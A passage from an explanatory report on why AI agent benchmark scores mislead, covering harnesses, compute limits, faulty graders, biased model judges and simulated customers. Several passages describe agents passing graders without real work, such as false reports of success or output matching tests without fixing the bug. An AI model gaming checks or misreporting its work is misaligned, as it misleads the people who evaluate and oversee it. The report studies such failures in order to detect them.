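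The repaired test has its own flaw, which is that a model must write out every record again to submit it, and this copying has little to do with handling a faulty service. Llama's score of zero therefore doesn't show that it handles faults badly, and it collected about 83% of the records in an intermediate version where the harness wrote the file. Strong models can fail at the copying too. Six models attempted a task with 750 records, each about 54 tokens long. Three of them had a budget of 6,000 tokens, enough to write about 111 records, which limited them to a recall of at most about 0.15 and an F1 score of at most 0.26. The other three had twice that budget, but none of the six scored above 0.127, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues left the task out of their results.

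### Which decisions the model has to make

They turn the lesson of the audit into a condition that anyone can check against a harness's code. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a benchmark claims to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A score is evidence about the model's ability only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

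so that every decision in the first set is also in the second. If the condition fails, there are two remedies. The benchmark's authors can hand the missing decisions back to the model, or they can relabel the score as a result for the whole system.

For ComtradeBench, relabelling gives an accurate and useful result. On the duplicates task, every system with the original harness submitted perfect records. A company that wants the data should prefer that harness to the new one, and might not need a language model. Handing the decisions back to the model suits someone who wants to know how it would cope where nobody has written such code. But this can also give the model chores that the benchmark wasn't meant to test, as happened with the copying.

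Leaving a decision to the model is necessary but not sufficient for that decision to distinguish one model from another. In the intermediate version, the model's only decision after a failed request was whether to retry or skip the page. No model skipped in 120 attempts, so the decision did not distinguish between them.

For the hypothetical memory team, the condition depends on what the team claims. In its contract, the team claims that the module returns useful information, so a script can decide which notes to save. To claim that its model had learned to manage its own memory, the team would need the model itself to decide what to save and when to look it up.

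### Large swings and small averages

ComtradeBench is an extreme case, since its harness left the model almost nothing to do. Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters on other benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points higher in one harness than in another.

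Public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled test with three harnesses of their own. The minimal one had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the agent's history and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of 100 coding tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

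| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each of the three models scores highest in one of the harnesses. Averaged over the grid, the variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models. Switching harnesses reversed the order of two models in six of nine possible comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point gap, which is one attempt in 200.

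Zhang, Motaali and colleagues saw a similar swing on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that comes with four harnesses. GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 tasks in one harness and 6 in another. Chance could account for much of that swing, because the sample is very small and a different combination of model and harness solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in an identical rerun.

In the largest study, by contrast, scores varied more across models than across harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model both in a general harness called Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 0.451, which is 5.2 times the 0.087 difference between the best and worst harnesses.

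### How both results can be true

Both results are averages over whichever models and harnesses the researchers chose. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, show how to take such averages apart. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and wrote each run's average score as a sum:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

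Here μ is the overall average. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far model *m*'s average across all harnesses lies above or below μ, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the same for harness *h* across all models. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the effect specific to that pair, such as when a harness suits one model unusually well. The last term is the variation between repeated runs, σ. Because every model ran in every harness equally often, the total variation splits exactly into model, harness, interaction and run-to-run variation.

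| Share of variation (%) | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The model matters most on average, while the harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variation. The agents seldom succeeded at the clinical data workflows, which helps explain why repeated runs vary so much on those tasks.

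Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the average squares of the model effects, the harness effects and the interactions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' ratio compares the variance between harnesses for a fixed model, averaged over models, with the variance between models in a fixed harness, averaged over harnesses. Wang and colleagues work out that the first is *B* + *C* and the second is *A* + *C*. Since both include *C*, the variance between harnesses is larger exactly when *B* is larger than *A*.

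In the coding grid, *A* is about 0.6, *B* is 16.7 and *C* is 1.8 (in squared percentage points), so *B* + *C* is 18.5 and *A* + *C* is 2.4, which gives the ratio of 7.8. The model effect is tiny and the harness effect large partly because Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were almost level on a public leaderboard and built their harnesses to range from bare to elaborate. Shi and colleagues did the reverse, with models from the small GPT-5 nano up to Claude Opus 4.6 and four finished harnesses. Neither ratio applies to agents in general, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not claim that theirs does. The ratio can change a lot with the choice of models. In Wang and colleagues' data on the questions about patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models with all five models, and 1.45 times with only three.

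Because of this interaction, a harness can change one model's score substantially while barely changing the average. Shi and colleagues also selected 82 difficult tasks from their benchmarks and ran nine models on them. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Several open models solved one or two fewer tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, than in Terminus-2. Averaged over all nine models, scores were 1.2 points lower in Terminus-2 than in the developers' harnesses.

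Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and found that no harness led consistently. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way. But with a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led one of the same two harnesses by 14 points. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of those 45 tasks, but so did rerunning the same harness, which is a reason to distrust small differences in score.

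It is hard to predict which models a harness will help. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that elaborate harnesses helped weaker models more, but on Shi and colleagues' difficult tasks, the three strongest models gained the most from their developers' harnesses. Even a single component can have opposite or unequal effects on different models. Wang and colleagues tested two models on the browser tasks after removing a planning tool from their own harness. One model's score fell from 0.18 to roughly zero, and the other's stayed at 0.44.

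Much of what a harness contributes may be getting the agent to deliver an answer at all. On the clinical calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. Answer rates for the same model differed by up to 0.54 between harnesses, while scores on the questions it answered in every harness mostly differed by 0.02 to 0.06. A low score caused by missing answers is therefore weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

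The evidence favours the model as the main cause of a difference in scores when models are far apart in ability, but when they are close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard, the harness can change their order. Teams also report most of their improvements in this close range, so a gain of a few points in one harness is weak support for a claim that the model itself improved.

### Disclosing the harness or fixing it

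Existing leaderboards can rarely show how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified and at first attributed 38% of the variation in ability to harnesses. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate the effects of models and harnesses. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the harness's share was 14% and the model's was 81%. With so few runs, the interval for the harness's share ran from 2% to 39%.

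Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the harness, including its tools, context handling, retry and stopping rules, and output checks. Readers can use the cards to see whether two scores came from different harnesses, but not to tell how much of the difference in scores the harnesses explain. For comparing models, the researchers accept either running every model in one fixed harness or varying both, with at least two models and two harnesses, and reporting the variation.

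Testing models in one fixed harness is cheaper, but the ranking strictly applies only to that harness. Bulut's results suggest that it often carries over well. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, he estimated the ability of 25 models without using any runs in Terminus-2, the reference harness, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus-2. When models differ widely in strength, a correlation that high can still leave models of similar strength in the wrong order. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) gives an example from a test of compliance with banking rules. Averaged over four models, the harnesses had compliance rates between 87.3% and 92.1%. Yet one model was the most compliant of the four in a harness with a reviewer and the least compliant in one where it had to search for the rules. The intervals overlap, so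 the exact ranks are uncertain.

Token use can differ between harnesses far more than the pass rate does. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### Memory, processors and time

Two runs with the same model and the same harness code can get different scores if one has more memory or processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processor time, and the benchmark recommends an amount for each task. Whoever runs the benchmark sets a guaranteed amount and a ceiling, and the system shuts down a container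 that exceeds the ceiling. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a more lenient service, and Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six ceilings, from the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest ceiling (p < 0.01), a difference as large as the memory team's original gain.

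Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40) because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the extra resources also began to help agents solve tasks. Errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than two points of the rise would have come from something else.

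In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but with little memory the container runs out before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours models that write their own mathematics, and a loose limit favours those that install packages, so the limit can change which model looks better.

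The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models but had not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises benchmark authors to specify the guaranteed amount and the upper limit separately, and to choose them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It says readers should be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match these settings.

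The memory team's contract fixes the limits on steps, tokens and time, but it also needs to fix the RAM and processors. Anthropic's staff also had the impression, which they had not measured, that pass rates vary with the time of day as traffic to the model's service changes. The memory team can guard against this by alternating runs of its agent's versions instead of running one version in the morning and another at night.

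Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, and the new version has fewer time-outs and errors than 3.0. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran into limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. With limits this generous, the pass rate mostly measures whether an agent can solve a task at all, rather than how quickly or cheaply it does so.

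The maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so scores on 4.0 are not comparable with scores on 3.0. The version number now indicates whether old scores remain valid after an update. The first digit changes for new tasks or different resources, and users then need to rerun their agents. The second changes when only the grader is different, so users can regrade existing attempts. The third changes for updates that don't affect scores, such as edits to the documentation.

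## The grader: whether the score follows correct work

Regrading a stored attempt can change its score, so every score depends partly on the grader. Four kinds of grader are common: exact match with a stored answer, a test suite that runs the agent's code, a state check that compares the agent's final files or database with the expected result, and a model judge.

Each kind of grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Exact match may reject "72 clips" because the stored answer is "72". A test suite may require something that isn't in the instructions, or may not run the broken part of the code. A state check can reject a solution that leaves the database in a different but acceptable state, and a model judge may accept an agent's false report that it finished the job.

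Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the full records of 496 attempts on four benchmarks for tool-using agents. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some incorrect attempts had passed and some correct ones had failed. The researchers offer their own benchmark, so they had some interest in finding faults. They also ran only one agent on each benchmark, so their audit can't show whether a grader makes the same errors with different agents, which is what matters for a claimed improvement.

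### How grading errors change a gain

Suppose a system correctly solves a share *p* of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share *a* of its correct solutions and accepts a share *b* of its wrong ones. The recorded score is

$$s = p(1 - a) + (1 - p)b$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for two systems, the recorded gain is

$$s_2 - s_1 = (1 - a - b)(p_2 - p_1)$$

Equal error rates therefore shrink a gain but cannot create one, and they preserve the order of the two systems if *a* + *b* is below 1. Unequal error rates can distort the comparison much more, as these invented results for the memory team show.

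| Grading errors | Correct work, without and with the module | Recorded scores | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of wrong work from both versions | 52%, 58% | 49.2%, 54.3% | 5.1 points |
| Rejects 10% of correct work, only from the version with the module | 52%, 58% | 52.0%, 52.2% | 0.2 points |
| Accepts 12.5% of wrong work, only from the version with the module | 52%, 52% | 52.0%, 58.0% | 6.0 points |

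In the last row, the grader scores 97% of all attempts correctly, yet the whole gain is false. A memory module could plausibly cause such an imbalance. If its notes preserve the exact output the tests check for, the agent may learn to produce that output without fixing the bug.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a grading error in an experiment with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. To grade an attempt, τ-bench takes a fingerprint of the agent's database, resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the two results. It then leaves the reference solution's data in place. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which grades each attempt once. But Chen's harness graded every attempt again after the session ended. The second grading compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed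 the database check.

Chen took the recorded actions from 4,320 attempts and replayed them on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and no failed attempt became a success. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| | Original score | Corrected score | Share of failed attempts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
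| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

When a grader passes nine failures in ten, the factor 1 − *a* − *b* is only about 0.1. Qwen3.7-Plus's lead of nearly nine points over DeepSeek would shrink to less than one point, and a three-point difference in how often the grader passed the two agents' failures was enough to put DeepSeek first. We still can't tell from the corrected scores which agent is best, because the two leading Qwen models are too close to separate on 30 tasks. The correction also doesn't remove a second fault, which is that the grader accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one.

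### Tools that report more than they do

A state check also depends on the benchmark's simulated tools. If a tool reports a change it never made, or makes one its description rules out, the grader may reward the wrong behaviour. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests for such faults by turning each tool's description into an executable contract, a set of conditions a program can check.

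One of the tools adds mobile data to a phone line in the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its description, which the agent can read, includes the condition "Line status must be Active". A person translated this condition into a logical test, cited the line of text it came from, and added that the tool must return an error and change nothing if the condition isn't met. A program then searched the simulated database for a case that breaks the condition and found a customer with a suspended line. When the program called the tool to add 40 gigabytes, the tool added the data, billed the customer $80 and reported success. The tool's code contained the check, but somebody had disabled it.

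MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with electronic health records, has a more serious problem. When an agent asks to write to a record, the software replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code performs the write. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader looks for the success message as evidence that the write happened. Half of the 300 tasks require a write, and the grader never reads the record back in any of them. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure how often an agent sent the right request rather than how often a record changed.

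Bellibatlu and colleagues first audited 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed that seven were faulty. They also confirmed the grading fault in MedAgentBench. They chose two of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects there, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common faults are in benchmarks generally. They then extended the audit to every tool that changes data, but only for AgentDojo, a benchmark of security in tool use. At least 5 of those 25 tools did not match their descriptions.

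A faulty tool affects a score only if an agent triggers the fault. No reference solution in τ²-bench triggers either of the benchmark's two confirmed defects, which are the disabled check in a telecom tool and an airline tool's failure to release the seats of a cancelled booking. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore triggered the telecom defect deliberately. They took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution adds data, and inserted one step that suspends the line beforehand and another that restores it afterwards. The grader gave all 1,120 modified solutions full marks. When they repaired the tool, it refused to add the data and the grader failed all 1,120. So the benchmark can reward the defect, but the experiment does not show how often real agents add data to a suspended line.

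When the researchers planted faults in real tools, the checker caught 11 and missed 33 of those it could score. In 29 of the 33 misses, a condition covered the fault but no trial call revealed it. None of the checker's 25 flags on planted faults was a false alarm, but it did flag two of five sound tools chosen because they looked faulty. Most of the original findings came from people reading the code, so a clean report from the checker is weak evidence that a tool works.

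### Terminal-Bench 2.0: wrong scores, similar order

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and deliberate attempts to cheat it before its release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of these, the instructions did not match the tests. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the release. In 29%, the time, memory or other resources were inadequate. Some tasks had more than one defect.

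One task asked for a faster database query, but an agent could write a good query and still fail. The tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. The tests also expected a different dialect of the query language from the one the instructions asked for, according to the release note for the repaired version (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the agents' ranking barely changed. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Before the repair, agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time, often because the tests rejected valid solutions. After the repair, they passed each more than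 half the time.

The ranking held because the old tests rejected correct work from many agents, so the repairs raised the scores of most of the stronger ones. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and these agents could rarely solve them. Some of the repairs also made the tests stricter.

A faulty grader can therefore distort absolute scores without changing the ranking much. But individual agents moved by up to three places, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which had the largest gain, rose three. A team comparing two versions of the same agent is usually looking for a difference small enough for such faults to affect the result. In Chen's experiment, where the grader accepted most failed attempts, the order at the top changed. ComtradeBench's original grader gave invented records the same score as correct ones, so it could not have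 produced a meaningful ranking.

### Calibrating a model judge

Tests and state checks are little use for grading a research summary, so many benchmarks use model judges. One way to calibrate a judge is to compare its scores with the choices of people who cannot see those scores. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) did this in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, a study of memory systems, including their own, that answer questions by retrieving passages from scientific papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. Human assessors compared 112 pairs of answers without seeing the systems' names or the scores, and chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie.

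| Difference in the judge's scores | Pairs where people chose a winner | Judge preferred the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| 2 to 4 points | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 4 points or more | 29 | 29 (100%) |

The assessors called the other 51 pairs a tie. Agreement over all the votes was highest, at 77%, when the researchers also treated a difference of up to one point in the judge's scores as a tie. They conclude that the judge has a resolution of about one point in ten. That may slightly overstate its precision, since the judge did no better than chance across all pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, and the researchers advise against ranking systems on differences of one to two points.

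Averaging over many questions can reveal a smaller difference between systems than the judge can detect in one pair of answers. Sheverev and colleagues report a gain of 0.50 points from adding keyword search to a simple retrieval system, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.79 over 98 questions. But averaging does not remove a judge's bias toward a feature of every answer from one system.

Using several judges doesn't fully solve this, because they may share the same preference. Rankings by three leading models correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 in this study, though on only six questions. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but the comparison with people is better evidence that the scores follow answer quality.

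### Judges that favour relatives and longer answers

A judge's favouritism towards its own model family is difficult to measure, because that family's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily favouritism and real differences in quality get confused. Judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. The Qwen judge gave answers from the Qwen family 62.0% of the available support and answers from other families 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 percentage points. By the same calculation, the Yi judge showed almost no bias.

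Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge shows how much a judge favors its own family. Judges from the other three families gave the Qwen answers 54.4%, which was 7.6 points less than the Qwen judge gave them. The Yi judge gave the Yi answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%, also a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's bias had been hidden because its answers were weaker. Across the four families, judges favored their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of the comparisons when the two answers swapped places, so each comparison needs to be run in both orders.

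Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges from the same model family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did.

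The judges were not shown which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 positions. Hiding the names is sensible, but it clearly isn't enough to remove the bias. The judges may be responding to style, or to text that resembles their own output. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the reduction does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

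An answer twice as long also tended to rank 1.31 places higher, even after adjusting for which model wrote it. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can cover more. The planned physician review is incomplete, so nobody yet knows how far these judges' preferences differ from expert opinion.

If both versions of an agent use the same model, a judge's preference for that model's family should largely cancel out. A preference for longer answers will still skew the comparison if the change makes the answers longer. A company that compares its own model with a rival's should at least include judges from model families unrelated to either.

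### The same judge on another day

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to know whether a model could tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be correct. They first set minimum standards for the model's consistency, and it failed them. In one test, the model assessed four partial solutions to each arithmetic problem twice. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.400, below the preregistered requirement of 0.90. In another, the researchers sent 100 requests to rank ten candidates and repeated them exactly a day later. Only 78 rankings were identical, against a requirement of 99.

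The problems themselves largely caused the first failure. In about 84% of them, all four solutions were correct or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two of the model's scores was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but repeating the scoring typically changed a score by 0.007. More sampling did not help. In 500 simulations by Zhu and Zhang, a design with 748,000 calls never met the standard.

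How serious the second failure is depends on what the rankings are for. In the same 100 repeats, the top choice stayed the same 95% of the time, and any two candidates kept their order 98.6% of the time. A benchmark that uses only the judge's first choice would have a much smaller problem than the figure of 78 suggests. Zhu and Zhang had chosen the stricter measure beforehand and kept to it.

Repeated judgments agreed 80.5% of the time when made on the same day and 80.0% when made on different days. Zhu and Zhang found similar instability at four providers, and running a model on their own server helped only when the server was lightly loaded. A model's name and a saved prompt therefore do not fully specify a grader. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that their standards could not be met, so it makes sense to measure a judge's consistency before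 setting a threshold for it.

### Simulated customers

In τ-bench and its successors, another language model plays the customer. The information it gives the agent, and when it gives it, can affect the result before grading begins. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of the benchmark's tasks with the same agent, then compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated users.

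The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. Simulated users also rated the agent more favourably than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. The people were paid volunteers playing a part, and real customers with a cancelled flight might be even harder for the agent to help.

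A simulated user can also break its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports violations in nearly a quarter of successful attempts on τ-bench tasks, and the most common kind hardly affects the agent's score. An agent may therefore succeed through a conversation that the task's author never intended.

It is less clear whether this distorts comparisons between agents. Zhou and colleagues used one agent, as did *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which acknowledges that it cannot show whether the effects differ between agents. If an easy customer helps every agent equally, comparisons may still be valid. But an agent that is good at asking for missing information would have little chance to show it with a customer who volunteers everything.

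Chen's experiments suggest that changing the simulated customer can affect the agent in ways that are hard to predict. When the customer switched from English to Chinese, one agent stopped making progress in 13.2% of retail conversations, up from 6.5%, but in only 4.3% of airline conversations, down from 9.7%. A team that uses simulated customers should therefore fix the customer's model, prompt and language in its contract, and have people play the customer in a sample of tasks.

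### Testing the grader before using it

Testing the grader on work of known quality would have revealed many of these faults. The following submissions are easy to prepare.

| Submission | Verdict it should get | Fault that another verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Fail | The grader passes work that nobody did |
| A report of success with no work behind it | Fail | The grader relies on the agent's account |
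| Invented results in the right format | Fail | The grader checks form but not content |
| A nearly correct answer, such as 720 for 72 | Fail | The matching is too loose |
| The reference solution | Pass | The task or its tests are broken |
| A correct solution by another method | Pass | The tests demand one particular method |
| The same attempt twice, and in a different order among others | The same each time | Grading leaves something behind |

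The reference solution needs to be rerun after the benchmark has been in use for a while, because outside changes can break a task that once worked. Buchanan and colleagues relied on reruns to find tasks broken this way, since some of their AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks were affected.

Chen measured how much such checks catch by planting faults in three graders. A basic set of checks, which included an empty attempt and the reference solution, detected 34 of 57 faulty versions. A fuller set detected 54 and used less than twice as much compute. It also tested attempts in a different order, alternative spellings of a correct answer, and an error in the middle of grading. But Chen designed both the faults and the checks, and the fuller set still missed the loose matching of numbers because it contained no nearly correct answer.

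The memory team's contract already requires the reference solution to pass and the unrepaired code to fail on every task. The team should add a fake repair, such as code that returns the values in the tests without fixing the bug. This check will not reveal grading errors that depend on how each version of the agent works, so people also need to regrade real attempts.

For each version, the team can draw 100 passes and 100 failures at random, mix them all together and hide which version produced them. If a version scores *s*, and the reviewers find that a share *u* of its passes are wrong and a share *v* of its failures are correct, its corrected score is

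$$p = s(1 - u) + (1 - s)v$$

For example, if *s* = 58%, *u* = 5% and *v* = 10%, the corrected score is 59.3%. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed about 10.8 minutes per attempt, so reviewing all 400 attempts from the two versions would take about 72 hours. Reviewing a smaller sample takes less time but gives a rougher correction. With either approach, the reviewers should regrade passes and failures from both versions. If they look only for unfairly rejected work from the new version, they can raise its score but never lower it.

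## Chance: repeated runs, error bars and reliability

Even with a perfect grader, the hypothetical memory team would probably not get exactly 52% and 58% if it repeated its comparison. Chance affects a benchmark result in four ways. The benchmark contains one set of tasks and could have contained another. The model samples its answers, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If the change involved retraining, random elements of training, such as the order of the examples, also affect the result. And a team that tries several versions and reports the highest score may have picked a version that scored well partly by luck.

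Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of an agent's score *A* on a randomly drawn task *x* into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}[A \mid x]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}[A \mid x]\big]$$

The first term is the data noise, which is how much the agent's average score differs from task to task. The second is the prediction noise, which is how much its score varies between attempts at the same task.

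Rerunning the same tasks reveals only the prediction noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and never change an answer, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeated runs would show the same two-point lead every time. But over different sets of 100 questions, each score would have a standard deviation of about five points, so the lead could easily reverse on a new set.

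That matters only if the claim extends beyond the benchmark's own tasks. Stenstrom and colleagues drew this distinction for their 128 tasks, and NIST, the US standards agency, draws it too. The memory team wants to know about bug fixes it has not yet seen, so its error bars have to cover both kinds of noise.

### Twelve more tasks out of 200

The two pass rates leave out something the team knows, which is how each agent did on each task.

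| | Solved with the module | Failed with the module |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved without it** | 86 | 18 |
| **Failed without it** | 30 | 66 |

The new system alone solves 30 tasks and the old one alone solves 18. On the other 152 tasks the module made no difference to the result. A paired comparison scores each task +1, −1 or 0 and averages these differences, which gives 0.06. The standard error of that average is

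$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(30 + 18)/200 - 0.06^2}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −0.7 to 12.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with no gain and with a gain twice the observed one.

If the team had tested the two agents on separate sets of 200 tasks, it would need the unpaired formula:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.050$$

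That interval is wider, from −3.7 to 15.7 points. Pairing helps because mostly the same tasks are hard for both agents, so a task's difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors.

Readers of a leaderboard usually have only the pass rates, but Wang gives a way to estimate the paired standard error from one model's pass rate, *p*, and the number of tasks, *n*. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error was usually close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the memory team, this formula gives 3.5 points, compared with 3.4 from the full data. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, if two agents each solve about half the tasks and are run once, their pass rates would need to differ by roughly 4.4 points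 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. It uses only the 48 tasks on which the two agents' results differ. If the module has no effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either agent. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would then occur about 11% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.11), which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

None of this suggests that the module is useless, because the test was too small to tell. The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If the module really adds six points, a comparison on 200 tasks would produce an interval entirely above zero only about 41% of the time. The number of tasks needed for 80% power is

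$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.2364}{0.06^2} \approx 515$$

where 0.2364 is the variance of the differences between the two agents. With only 200 tasks, the true gain would have to be about 9.6 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

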